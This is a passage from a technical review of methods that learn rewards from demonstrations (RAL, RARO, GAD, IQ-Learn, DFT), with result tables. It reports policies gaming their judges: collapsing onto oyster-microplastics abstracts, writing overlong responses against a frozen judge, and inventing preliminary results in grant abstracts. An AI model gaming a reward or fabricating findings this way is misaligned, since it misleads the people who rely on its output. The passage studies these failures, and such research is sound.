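Bou and colleagues first chose tasks where a program can check the answer, but they used the program only to evaluate RAL. In the multiplication task, the model multiplies pairs of four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, it edits a Python file so that an expression using each of three or four given numbers once equals a target. In SMILES-to-formula, it works out a molecule's formula from its SMILES string, which encodes the chemical structure as text. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters for multiplication, 1.7 billion for Countdown-Code and 8 billion for SMILES-to-formula.

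| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge's score multiplied by verifiable reward | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

The multiplication and SMILES columns show the share of correct answers. The Countdown-Code column shows the average reward, where a passing solution gets 1 and a readable but wrong one gets 0.2. SFT's 0.449 therefore means that between 31% and 45% of its solutions passed. VARL, a related method by Damani and colleagues, also multiplies a judge's score by a verifier's result.

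RAL's small leads over the verifiable reward on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margins of error of about 0.02 on each score. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines and reported each method's best held-out score during training, so RAL had more chances to record a high score. The results suggest that RAL can match a verifier if it trains for longer, but they don't show that it is better on these two tasks.

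The formula for the ideal judge predicts a match for multiplication. When a prompt has a single right answer and the demonstration always gives it, every wrong answer scores 0 and the right answer scores 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the policy's probability of giving it. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so it would make the same update with this judge as with a program that returns 1 or 0. As *p* approaches 1, the judge can no longer tell the policy's answers from demonstrations, and its accuracy falls to 50%. In the multiplication runs, judge accuracy approached 50%, but its scores still tracked how close each answer was to the true product.

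An imperfect judge can do better than a verifier by giving partial credit. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt gets the same reward. If a policy is right 10% of the time, all eight of its attempts will be wrong on about 43% of prompts, and it will learn nothing from those prompts with a pass-or-fail verifier. A judge can still score some wrong answers above others, which Bou and colleagues offer as a possible reason for RAL's lead over the verifier on SMILES. But one of their baselines suggests that partial credit explains little of that lead. The baseline multiplies the judge's score by the verifier's result, so every wrong answer gets zero, yet it reached 0.776, about the same as RAL with a judge of equal size and above the verifier's 0.679.

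Larger judges helped. On Countdown-Code, the smaller judges stopped improving the policy or made it worse, the 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifier baselines, and the 32-billion-parameter judge passed them after 4,000 steps. That largest judge is about 19 times the size of the policy it trained and adds to the cost of training, though developers can discard it afterwards.

Bou and colleagues attribute the effect of size to larger judges inferring more of the task's structure from examples. Memorisation may also contribute. The multiplication run went through its 20,000 problems about 19 times, so the judge could have memorised many of the correct products, and larger models generally memorise more easily. The judge's instructions also gave it information beyond the demonstrations. For multiplication, they described the reference as the exact product, and for Countdown-Code,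 they listed the rules for a valid solution. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code demonstrations, and a program removed the wrong ones.

The policy's gains are still real, since the test problems were new to it. But when each prompt has one right answer, a developer who has the demonstrations could simply check the policy's answers against them. RAL would be most useful where many answers are acceptable and no such check exists.

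### Where the lead over SFT comes from

RAL scored 0.949 on multiplication and SFT scored 0.005, but the models were tested under very different conditions. RAL's policy could write up to 2,048 tokens, including its working, before giving a product. The SFT model had learned to give the product straight away, and Bou and colleagues tested it with reasoning switched off and a limit of 128 tokens. Multiplying four-digit numbers without working is hard even for a person, so much of the gap may come from being allowed to reason. A verifiable reward gave the policy nearly the same advantage over SFT.

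The SMILES-to-formula results support this reading. Counting atoms apparently requires fewer explicit reasoning steps, and SFT, which learned from the same demonstrations as RAL's judge, scored 0.945 without any, well ahead of RAL and both verifier baselines.

A fairer test would let every method reason and vary only the reward. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) come closest to this in *Escaping the Verifier*. They note that SFT on bare answers cannot easily train reasoning, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every reasoning trace that might lead to it, and that sum is impossible to compute. They learn a reward instead, and derive the same update as Li and colleagues.

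Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), shows the judge a demonstrated answer and a policy answer to the same question. The judge reasons about them, then either picks the one it thinks is the demonstration or declares a tie. It earns 1 for a correct pick and, in a typical setting, 0.55 for a tie. Guessing between two indistinguishable answers would earn 0.5 on average, so the judge does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Without the tie option, the policy's reward for an indistinguishable answer would be random. The policy earns 1 when the judge mistakes its answer for the demonstration and a smaller amount for a tie. A single network serves as both policy and judge. Half of the judge's examples come from a replay buffer, which Cai and colleagues added because the policy had learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks.

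They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT on answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| SFT on answers with added reasoning | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 |
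| Repeated DPO, demonstration over own answer | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RL, reward from the policy's own probabilities | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| RL with a verifiable reward | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The fifth row is the most useful comparison because its policy reasons and trains by RL without a judge. The reward depends on the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrated answer after its own reasoning. On DeepMath with the 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 7 points above SFT, and RARO scored another 8.2 points above that. By this estimate, the judge accounts for a little over half of RARO's lead over SFT. The judge added fewer points for smaller models, with a gain of 3.6 at 1.5 billion parameters. On Countdown, RL without a judge barely improved on the starting model.

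On Countdown, RARO's score rose from 33.1% with a budget of 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while SFT without reasoning stayed at 40.7% whatever the budget. Repeated DPO, which uses the same contrast as SPIN and IRFT, did worse than plain SFT on DeepMath at every model size.

RARO scored below the verifiable reward in every comparison, by 3.3 points on Countdown and by 6.7 to 9.6 on DeepMath. It also needed more training steps on Countdown, because the judge's rewards are not very informative until it learns to tell demonstrations from model output. Cai and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the judge saw one answer at a time, and to 35.9% when the judge gave a verdict without reasoning. RAL's judge works under both restrictions and still matched a verifier. The most likely reasons are that RAL's judges were often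 much larger than the policy and that answers to its tasks are easier to check than DeepMath's. RAL also reads a probability from the judge, whereas RARO samples a verdict. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same task, so it is hard to know which of these differences matters most.

RARO's judge can also be useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the judge to run a knockout tournament among them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

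SFT can also teach a model to reason if the demonstrations include reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares SFT on expert reasoning traces with a reward learned from the same traces. A judge is trained to tell good traces from bad ones. Good traces are those written by an expert and those in which the policy reached the expert's final answer. Bad traces are those in which the policy reached a different answer and expert traces with errors deliberately inserted. Both classes include the policy's writing to stop the judge from relying on style. The judge scores individual tokens, and its log-odds provide the reward.

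The judge scored only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token, depending on the version. With the best version chosen for each combination of model and dataset, the learned reward beat SFT in seven of nine combinations. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with SFT. Llama3.1-8B did better with SFT on the other two datasets, which cover medical and general scientific questions. Choosing the best of three versions favours the learned reward, and some of the wins are small compared with the margins of error.

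Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of the nine cases, which weakens the case that expert reasoning teaches the judge which individual steps are good. Separating the policy's traces by whether they reach the expert's answer also supplies much of the information that a verifiable reward would use. On problems with a single right answer, the method is therefore close to RL with an answer key. Token-level scores can still help find reasoning errors, which Fanconi and colleagues report locating with up to 86.1% accuracy.

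### Frozen judges and narrow outputs

To test RAL on a task without a right answer, Bou and colleagues collected 5,000 biomedical abstracts and repeatedly gave an 8-billion-parameter policy the same instruction, to write a plausible research abstract. The instruction never mentioned biomedicine. In one run, they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge alongside the policy. In another, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and kept its weights frozen. They showed Haiku a real abstract next to the generated one and told it that the real ones were medical or biomedical. The policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one and 0 otherwise.

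The reward from Haiku rose steadily while the abstracts became increasingly alike. By the end, 125 of 128 described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the target field, though their wording varied. With the co-trained judge, nearly all abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity fell at first, then recovered to about its starting level.

The policy that kept writing about oysters resembles the one in the greeting example that only ever says "Hello". Haiku compared one abstract at a time with a real one, so it could not notice that the policy kept returning to the same subject. A judge in training would soon learn that an abstract about oysters and microplastics almost certainly came from the policy. However, the two runs differed in more than whether the judge kept learning. Haiku was a different model that had never trained on the abstracts, and it gave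 a pass-or-fail reward instead of a probability.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, provide a cleaner comparison. They train a smaller student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using its text but not its probabilities, which they cannot see. The usual approach is SFT on the teacher's responses. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses a judge, which is a Bradley–Terry reward model built from a copy of the student and trained to prefer the teacher's responses to the student's. The student trains with GRPO on the judge's scores.

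When Chi and colleagues trained the same kind of judge in advance and froze it, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. They saw no exploitation over thousands of steps when the judge kept training. This comparison supports the idea that continuing to train the judge prevents over-optimisation more strongly than the Haiku run does, because both judges came from the same teacher and student models.

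Their finding on judge size conflicts with RAL's. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and doubling the judge's size for a 7-billion-parameter student made almost no difference. They conclude that the judge and the student need to be evenly matched. RAL's gate may explain part of the disagreement, because it holds back a judge that is winning too easily. The tasks also differ. A stronger judge can detect more wrong answers in arithmetic, but in chat it may mostly detect finer differences in style.

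GAD also needs a warm-up, in which the student goes through one pass of SFT on the teacher's responses while the judge learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. Without the judge's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, compared with 49.2 from SFT alone and 50.8 from the full method.

### Writing that passes as genuine

Adversarial rewards are mostly of interest for writing and other tasks that no program can check. GAD's main tests were on chat, with GPT-4o scoring the responses. SFT raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 50.6, while GAD raised it to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. On three other sets of instructions, SFT helped little or lowered the score, while GAD improved it. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's responses more than half the time. Length may partly explain these results, since the GAD student's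 responses to the main test set averaged 439 tokens, compared with 319 for the SFT student and 329 for the teacher.

In RARO's poetry test, GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of comparisons after RARO and 5.9% after SFT. Training with RARO was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The rewards of the policy and the judge fluctuated, as did the quality of the poems, though the overall trend was upwards.

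Bou and colleagues chose a more specialised kind of writing, abstracts for grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their policy, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote each abstract from the grant's title. The judge had 235 billion parameters and trained on almost 20,000 real abstracts. Evaluators then saw a new title with the real abstract and a generated one, and tried to pick out the generated one. The human evaluators had or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field. The table shows how often evaluators chose wrongly, which would be 50% of the time if they guessed at random.

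| Writer of the generated abstract | Five language models, average | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after RAL | 35% | 55% |
| Policy before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| SFT on the real abstracts | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude and Gemini is uneven because none of them had trained on NIH abstracts for this task. The SFT model had, and the gap between 4% and 35% is large, although the SFT model again answered without reasoning. The human results are less decisive. People mistook the untrained policy's abstracts for real ones 44% of the time, and RAL's 55% has a margin of error of nine points, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

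The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the policy found new ways to fool it, then recovered. Its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high, which suggests that it could still detect the methods the policy had used earlier. Bou and colleagues read a sample of abstracts and found that later ones were better argued, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments designed to test those hypotheses.

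Those preliminary findings had no research behind them. One generated abstract, on acute kidney injury, reports that a treatment worked better in mice than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. The policy had received only a title, with no results to report. All five models and most of the human evaluators mistook this abstract for the real one. Genuine applicants often cite preliminary data, so a judge trained on their abstracts rewards text that does the same, and it cannot check whether the data exist. The experiment shows that RAL can teach a model to write like successful applicants, but not whether the proposed research would be any good. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge as a next step.

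### Comparing features without a judge

A judge free to use any difference between two sets of texts may rely on an irrelevant one. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the judge to a few named features, such as length and helpfulness, so that people can see what it rewards. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained judge. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), uses a frozen copy of the starting model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, its features, taken from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. Training then moves the average features of the policy's continuations towards those of the demonstrated text.

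For each passage, the policy writes *n* continuations. If φ(*y*) stands for the features of the demonstrated continuation, the *j*-th sample earns

$$r_j=2\,\phi(\tilde y_j)^\top\phi(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\tilde y_j)^\top\phi(\tilde y_k)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other samples. In the simplest case, where the features record only which answer appeared, the average reward for an answer is 2(π^E − π). If the policy produces "Hello" and "Hi" equally often, the average reward is 0.2 for "Hello" and −0.2 for "Hi". If it shifts to producing only "Hello", the rewards become −0.8 for "Hello" and 0.8 for "Hi". Because the formula includes the policy's current samples, the reward corrects itself as the policy changes, as it would with a co-trained judge.

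Matching averages guarantees matching distributions only if the features are rich enough. Jelassi and colleagues expect their features to come close because they combine thousands of internal values, but this is a hypothesis. A frozen feature network would miss any difference that the starting model doesn't represent, and it can't learn to detect that difference later.

EBFT beat SFT on coding questions, raw code from GitHub and translation. It was competitive with RL with verifiable rewards where a verifier existed, even though the policy wrote only eight tokens at a time during training. RL with verifiable rewards raised accuracy but made the model much worse at predicting held-out demonstrations. EBFT predicted them better than SFT did, which is surprising because SFT trains the model to predict demonstrations. EBFT's training objective can include the SFT loss as a second term, so EBFT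 is best seen as an addition to likelihood training. Its policy continues the demonstrated text without reasoning first, so its lead over SFT cannot come from extra reasoning, whereas much of RAL's lead may.

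## The case that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward

Some researchers think learning from demonstrations doesn't require a judge or a separate reward model. In their view, a fine-tuned model's token probabilities already define a reward, so developers should change the SFT loss, lower the learning rate or make better use of that reward.

The argument treats writing as a series of decisions. The state *s* is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action *a* is the next token. A language model first computes a raw score for each possible token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In reinforcement learning, *Q(s,a)* is the value of taking an action in a state, counting all later rewards, and *V(s)* is the value of the state itself. Reading the logits as *Q* gives

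$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

*Q* is also the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, *s′*, multiplied by a discount factor γ of at most 1. Putting the two together gives a reward for every token:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')$$

Even a language model with random weights has a reward in this sense. The reward is also ambiguous, because SFT depends only on the probabilities, which do not determine how the reward is divided among the tokens. For example, adding 5 to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the next token's reward by 5 and, with γ = 1, lowers the previous token's reward by 5. Over a whole response most of these shifts cancel, and the total reward is log π(y|x) plus a constant that depends on the prompt.

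### Likelihood with a penalty on values

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove some of this ambiguity by adding a term to the SFT loss. They adapted inverse soft-Q-learning (IQ-Learn), a method developed for control problems, which trains a policy to reach the same states and choose the same actions as the demonstrators, with a bonus for entropy, or randomness.

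The derivation begins like GAIL's, by rewriting the divergence between policy and demonstrators as a search over rewards. The known form of the best policy then removes the inner training loop, as it did in Li and colleagues' two-level problem. The value of the prompt equals the discounted sum of *V(s)* − γ*V(s′)* along any response, which means that training can compute it from demonstrations instead of the policy's own samples. Finally, the formula above replaces the reward with π and *V*. For the χ² divergence, which penalises squared differences, the loss becomes

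$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\Big[\lambda\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

The last term is the ordinary SFT loss. The expression inside the square is the token's reward, so the penalty keeps the rewards of demonstrated tokens close to zero. The penalty is smallest when a token's log-probability equals the change in value from one state to the next. Its strength is set by λ. At λ = 0 the loss is exactly the SFT loss, and nothing constrains the values.

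For example, suppose half of the demonstrated responses begin with "No" and always end the same way, while the other half begin with "Yes" and use three endings equally often. SFT gives each opening a probability of 50%. With γ = 1 and a value of zero at the end of a response, the penalty is zero when "No" has a probability of 25% and "Yes" has 75%, because all four complete responses are then equally likely. With λ above zero, the policy's probabilities fall between these and SFT's. The penalty favours openings that leave more ways to continue, which should make the output more varied but match the demonstrators less closely.

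### Accuracy, diversity and the model's own samples

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using GSM8K and XSUM, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The method performed slightly better than SFT and produced clearly more diverse outputs. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT did not work as well, because larger bonuses greatly reduced accuracy. On small subsets of XSUM, SFT overfitted and got worse as training went on. The value penalty prevented this.

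A small PaLM 2 model also improved on GSM8K, Reddit post summarization (TLDR) and English-to-German translation (WMT22). The table gives test-set translation scores in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In the right-hand column, the model's own samples made up 10% of the training mix.

| Penalty strength λ | Demonstrations only | With 10% own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 32.34 | 32.77 |
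| 0.05 | 34.84 | 34.50 |
| 0.1 | 34.51 | 34.56 |
| 0.3 | 34.79 | 34.84 |
| 0.5 | 34.63 | 34.39 |
| 0.7 | 35.68 | 34.17 |
| 1.0 | 33.69 | 34.29 |

Even the weakest penalty improved results by 2.5 points, and stronger ones added little more. SFT was overfitting on this task, so much of the gain may come from regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

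Training on the model's own samples made almost no difference to translation. On GSM8K it raised accuracy only slightly but improved diversity considerably. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy problem in which an agent sometimes slips off its path. When the agent could step back onto the path, training on its own experience raised its success rate by more than 11%. When it couldn't, the difference was within the margin of error. A language model cannot delete a wrong token it has written, so it cannot return to a state that the demonstrations cover. This weakens the argument that a reward helps by teaching a model to recover from drift, at least for single responses with no room for revision. A reasoning model can write "that was wrong" and start again, which is closer to the toy problem with recovery allowed.

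The same experiments included GAIL, which was much harder to train. The policy chooses when to end a response, so negative rewards for each token can teach it to stop immediately, and positive rewards can teach it to keep writing. On XSUM, models trained with GAIL often wrote up to the maximum length unless the team added the SFT loss. The T5 runs also had to start from an SFT checkpoint, and the team found GAIL very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2. RAL and GAD give one reward for a whole response, so extra tokens don't earn extra reward by themselves.

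### Whether the extracted reward tracks quality

To test the reward itself, Wulfmeier and colleagues summed the token rewards in each sampled response and compared the totals with standard metrics. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Metric | IQ-Learn reward | Plain likelihood (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1, word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
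| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | Correct final answer | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The low figure for GSM8K may be due to the metric, which checks only the final number and ignores the rest of the response.

These results support the altered loss but are evidence against the idea that ordinary SFT already contains a useful reward. The IQ-Learn figures also come from the version trained with 10% of the model's own samples. That version learns to separate demonstrations from the model's early, poor output, much as a judge does. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that it needed those samples for consistent correlations across tasks. The zero correlations for plain likelihood may have another explanation, however. SFT leaves the values undetermined, so the totals for each prompt's responses include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, and the correlations cover many prompts. Ranking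 several answers to the same prompt would remove that constant.

### A reward measured against an earlier checkpoint

The ambiguity matters less for a reward that compares two versions of the same model. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) first argues that SFT is exactly equivalent to inverse soft-Q-learning when γ = 1 and the reward is unregularised. The objective is then the total reward of the demonstrated answer minus the value of the prompt. If we substitute *r = Q − V(s′)* and sum over the tokens, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the log-probability of the answer. This agrees with Wulfmeier and colleagues' result at λ = 0.

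The algebra is right, but it holds for every choice of values, so it does not single out a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. Their theorem requires a strongly convex regulariser on the reward, such as a squared penalty, but the equivalence with SFT rules one out. Even with a squared penalty, a policy that matched the demonstrators perfectly would have a reward of zero everywhere. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the rewards taken from an SFT model.

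For training, they use a different reward:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s)$$

Here π_half is the checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half gets a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. This reward is the log-ratio from DPO without the β, with an earlier checkpoint as the reference model. Log-probabilities are never positive, so using them as rewards would penalise every extra token and favour very short answers. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probabilities largely removes that bias.

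Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, continues training the SFT model on its own responses. It raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the total reward from that token onwards. They tested it with four pretrained models, using the same 100,000 prompts for SFT and RL. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers after RL with the SFT model's answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 50% would mean no improvement over SFT.

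| Reward used for RL | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over halfway checkpoint, token by token | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Gain over halfway checkpoint, one total at the end | 57.9 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| SFT log-probability plus *V(s) − V(s′)* | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| SFT log-probability only | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |
| SPIN, for comparison | 55.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 58.6 |

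The full method also won on two other sets of prompts and raised MT-Bench scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 10. The win rates are not corrected for answer length, and GPT-4o may be biased toward longer answers.

The bottom two RL rows are a problem for the theory. According to the paper's proof, both rewards give the same average gradient, yet their win rates differ by 8 to 13 points. One possible reason is that the proof sets the value to zero at the end of a response, which SFT does not enforce. SFT log-probability, the simplest reward the equivalence supplies, never clearly improved on SFT. The gains depended on comparing with the halfway checkpoint, which worked better than much earlier or later ones.

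In one example, Li, Vu and colleagues changed a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong "2" received a low reward, while the surrounding tokens kept roughly the same rewards. This suggests that the reward can be used to locate a mistake, but one edited answer isn't enough to tell how often this works.

### The missing penalty for drift

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also start *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* by matching the demonstrators' distribution, but they replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best policy for a given reward then has the same form as in DPO, so the reward is again a log-ratio. They compare the distributions using total variation, which measures absolute differences in probability, and obtain the demonstrated answer's log-probability minus terms they treat as constants.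 They conclude that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward. The pretrained model's log-probability is one of those constants, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and SFT lacks the restraint that the KL penalty should provide.

The step that turns total variation into the SFT loss is valid only for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2. The general proof restricts the reward to this range, but the derivation of SFT drops the restriction, which leaves a gap. Keeping it would cap the reward and give a softer policy than SFT, as the cap did in the three-answer example. Without the restriction, the formula describes a divergence that is zero when two distributions match exactly and infinite otherwise. No KL penalty can outweigh an infinite divergence, which explains why the penalty disappears. SFT therefore requires an exact match, as does the unregularised objective in *Beyond Imitation*.

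Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested two remedies. The first lowered the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B, so that each step moves the model less. The second used other divergences whose losses keep a term that depends on the reference model. They fine-tuned on UltraChat, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

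| SFT method | Llama, SFT only | Llama, after DPO | Mistral, SFT only | Mistral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Smaller learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson χ² loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

The smaller learning rate helped a little before DPO and much more afterwards. The alternative losses made the SFT models slightly worse but the final models slightly better, so choosing the best SFT checkpoint would have led to a worse final model. The χ² loss resembles Wulfmeier and colleagues' penalty, with the reference model added. As printed, the two alternative losses omit the −*V(s₀)* term that the general formula requires, where *s₀* is the prompt, so they do not follow exactly from the theory.

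The learning-rate results are also less consistent than they appear in the table. With SimPO, another preference-learning method, Llama's win rate rose from 23.5% to 28.5%, but Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. The models trained at the usual learning rate were checkpoints released by SimPO's developers, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison. Lowering the learning rate is also a common way to stop a model from drifting, and it can be justified without a theory of implicit rewards.

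Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, change the loss in another way. They treat each demonstration as an answer with the highest possible score, 1, and minimise

$$\left[\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)-1\right]^2$$

They attribute its advantage to keeping the policy near the pretrained model, but the loss has no KL penalty and approaches zero only as the log-ratio goes to infinity. Instead, the loss weakens the push on answers that have already become much more likely. With their β of 0.01, the push falls by more than half once the log-ratio reaches 100, which is 0.25 per token for a 400-token answer.

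When Mistral-7B was trained on 20,000 UltraChat examples, it averaged 64.25 on the older Open LLM Leaderboard with this loss and 63.17 with SFT. Nearly all of the difference came from GSM8K. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.28 points higher with this loss than with SFT on the older leaderboard, but 0.17 points lower on the newer one. Wang, Bi and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss and chose a lower one for theirs, though the two losses also scale gradients differently.

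### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and the size of each update

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, find a reward in the gradient of SFT instead of in the logits. The SFT gradient can take the form of a policy gradient, the RL update that weights each of the policy's own samples by its reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

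A sampled answer gets a reward of 1 divided by its probability under the policy if it matches the demonstration *y\**, and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 1%, the reward is 100. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards destabilise training and make the model overfit to unlikely answers. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by the model's current probability for that token, which is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. In their reading, every demonstrated token then has a reward of 1.

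The diagnosis is doubtful, because SFT never samples from the policy. A reward of 100 on an answer that appears once in 100 samples gives an average weight of 1, and SFT applies that weight directly. For a demonstrated token with probability *p*, SFT raises the token's logit with a gradient of size 1 − *p*, which cannot exceed 1, while DFT uses a gradient of size *p*(1 − *p*).

| Current probability of demonstrated token | SFT push | DFT push |
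|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT therefore learns very little from tokens to which the model assigns low probability and mostly from those it already rates as likely. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes DFT as one way to weight each token's loss, which doesn't require the idea of a reward.

Whatever the explanation, the reported gains are large. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks.

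| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

The gains were largest for models that had already trained on a lot of mathematics, whose token probabilities are probably more reliable. The evaluation sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. DFT concentrates probability on likely tokens, so its models would make fewer random errors in this setting even if they had learned no more mathematics. Testing the DFT and SFT models at lower temperatures would help to separate this effect from any improvement in mathematical ability.

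Later work found that DFT's benefit depends on the data. In synthetic experiments, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that DFT can beat SFT when examples are too hard for the size of the dataset, but that it has trouble fitting very complex data. This would be expected from DFT's weights, since complex data contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that training small models on solutions with high reward scores hurt their mathematical reasoning under both SFT and DFT, which suggests that the data, not the loss, caused the harm.

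DFT can also reinforce the model's existing preferences, because the model's own probabilities set the token weights for its next update. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that DFT's objective approximates an RL objective more closely than SFT's does, but that the policy moves steadily away from the reference model and training becomes unstable. *PriFT* (2026) also finds that DFT drifts further from the pretrained model than SFT does, pushing likely tokens towards certainty and suppressing unlikely ones. It proposes computing the token weights with a frozen copy of the pretrained model, which requires running a second model during training but not training it.

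### What a reward would predict

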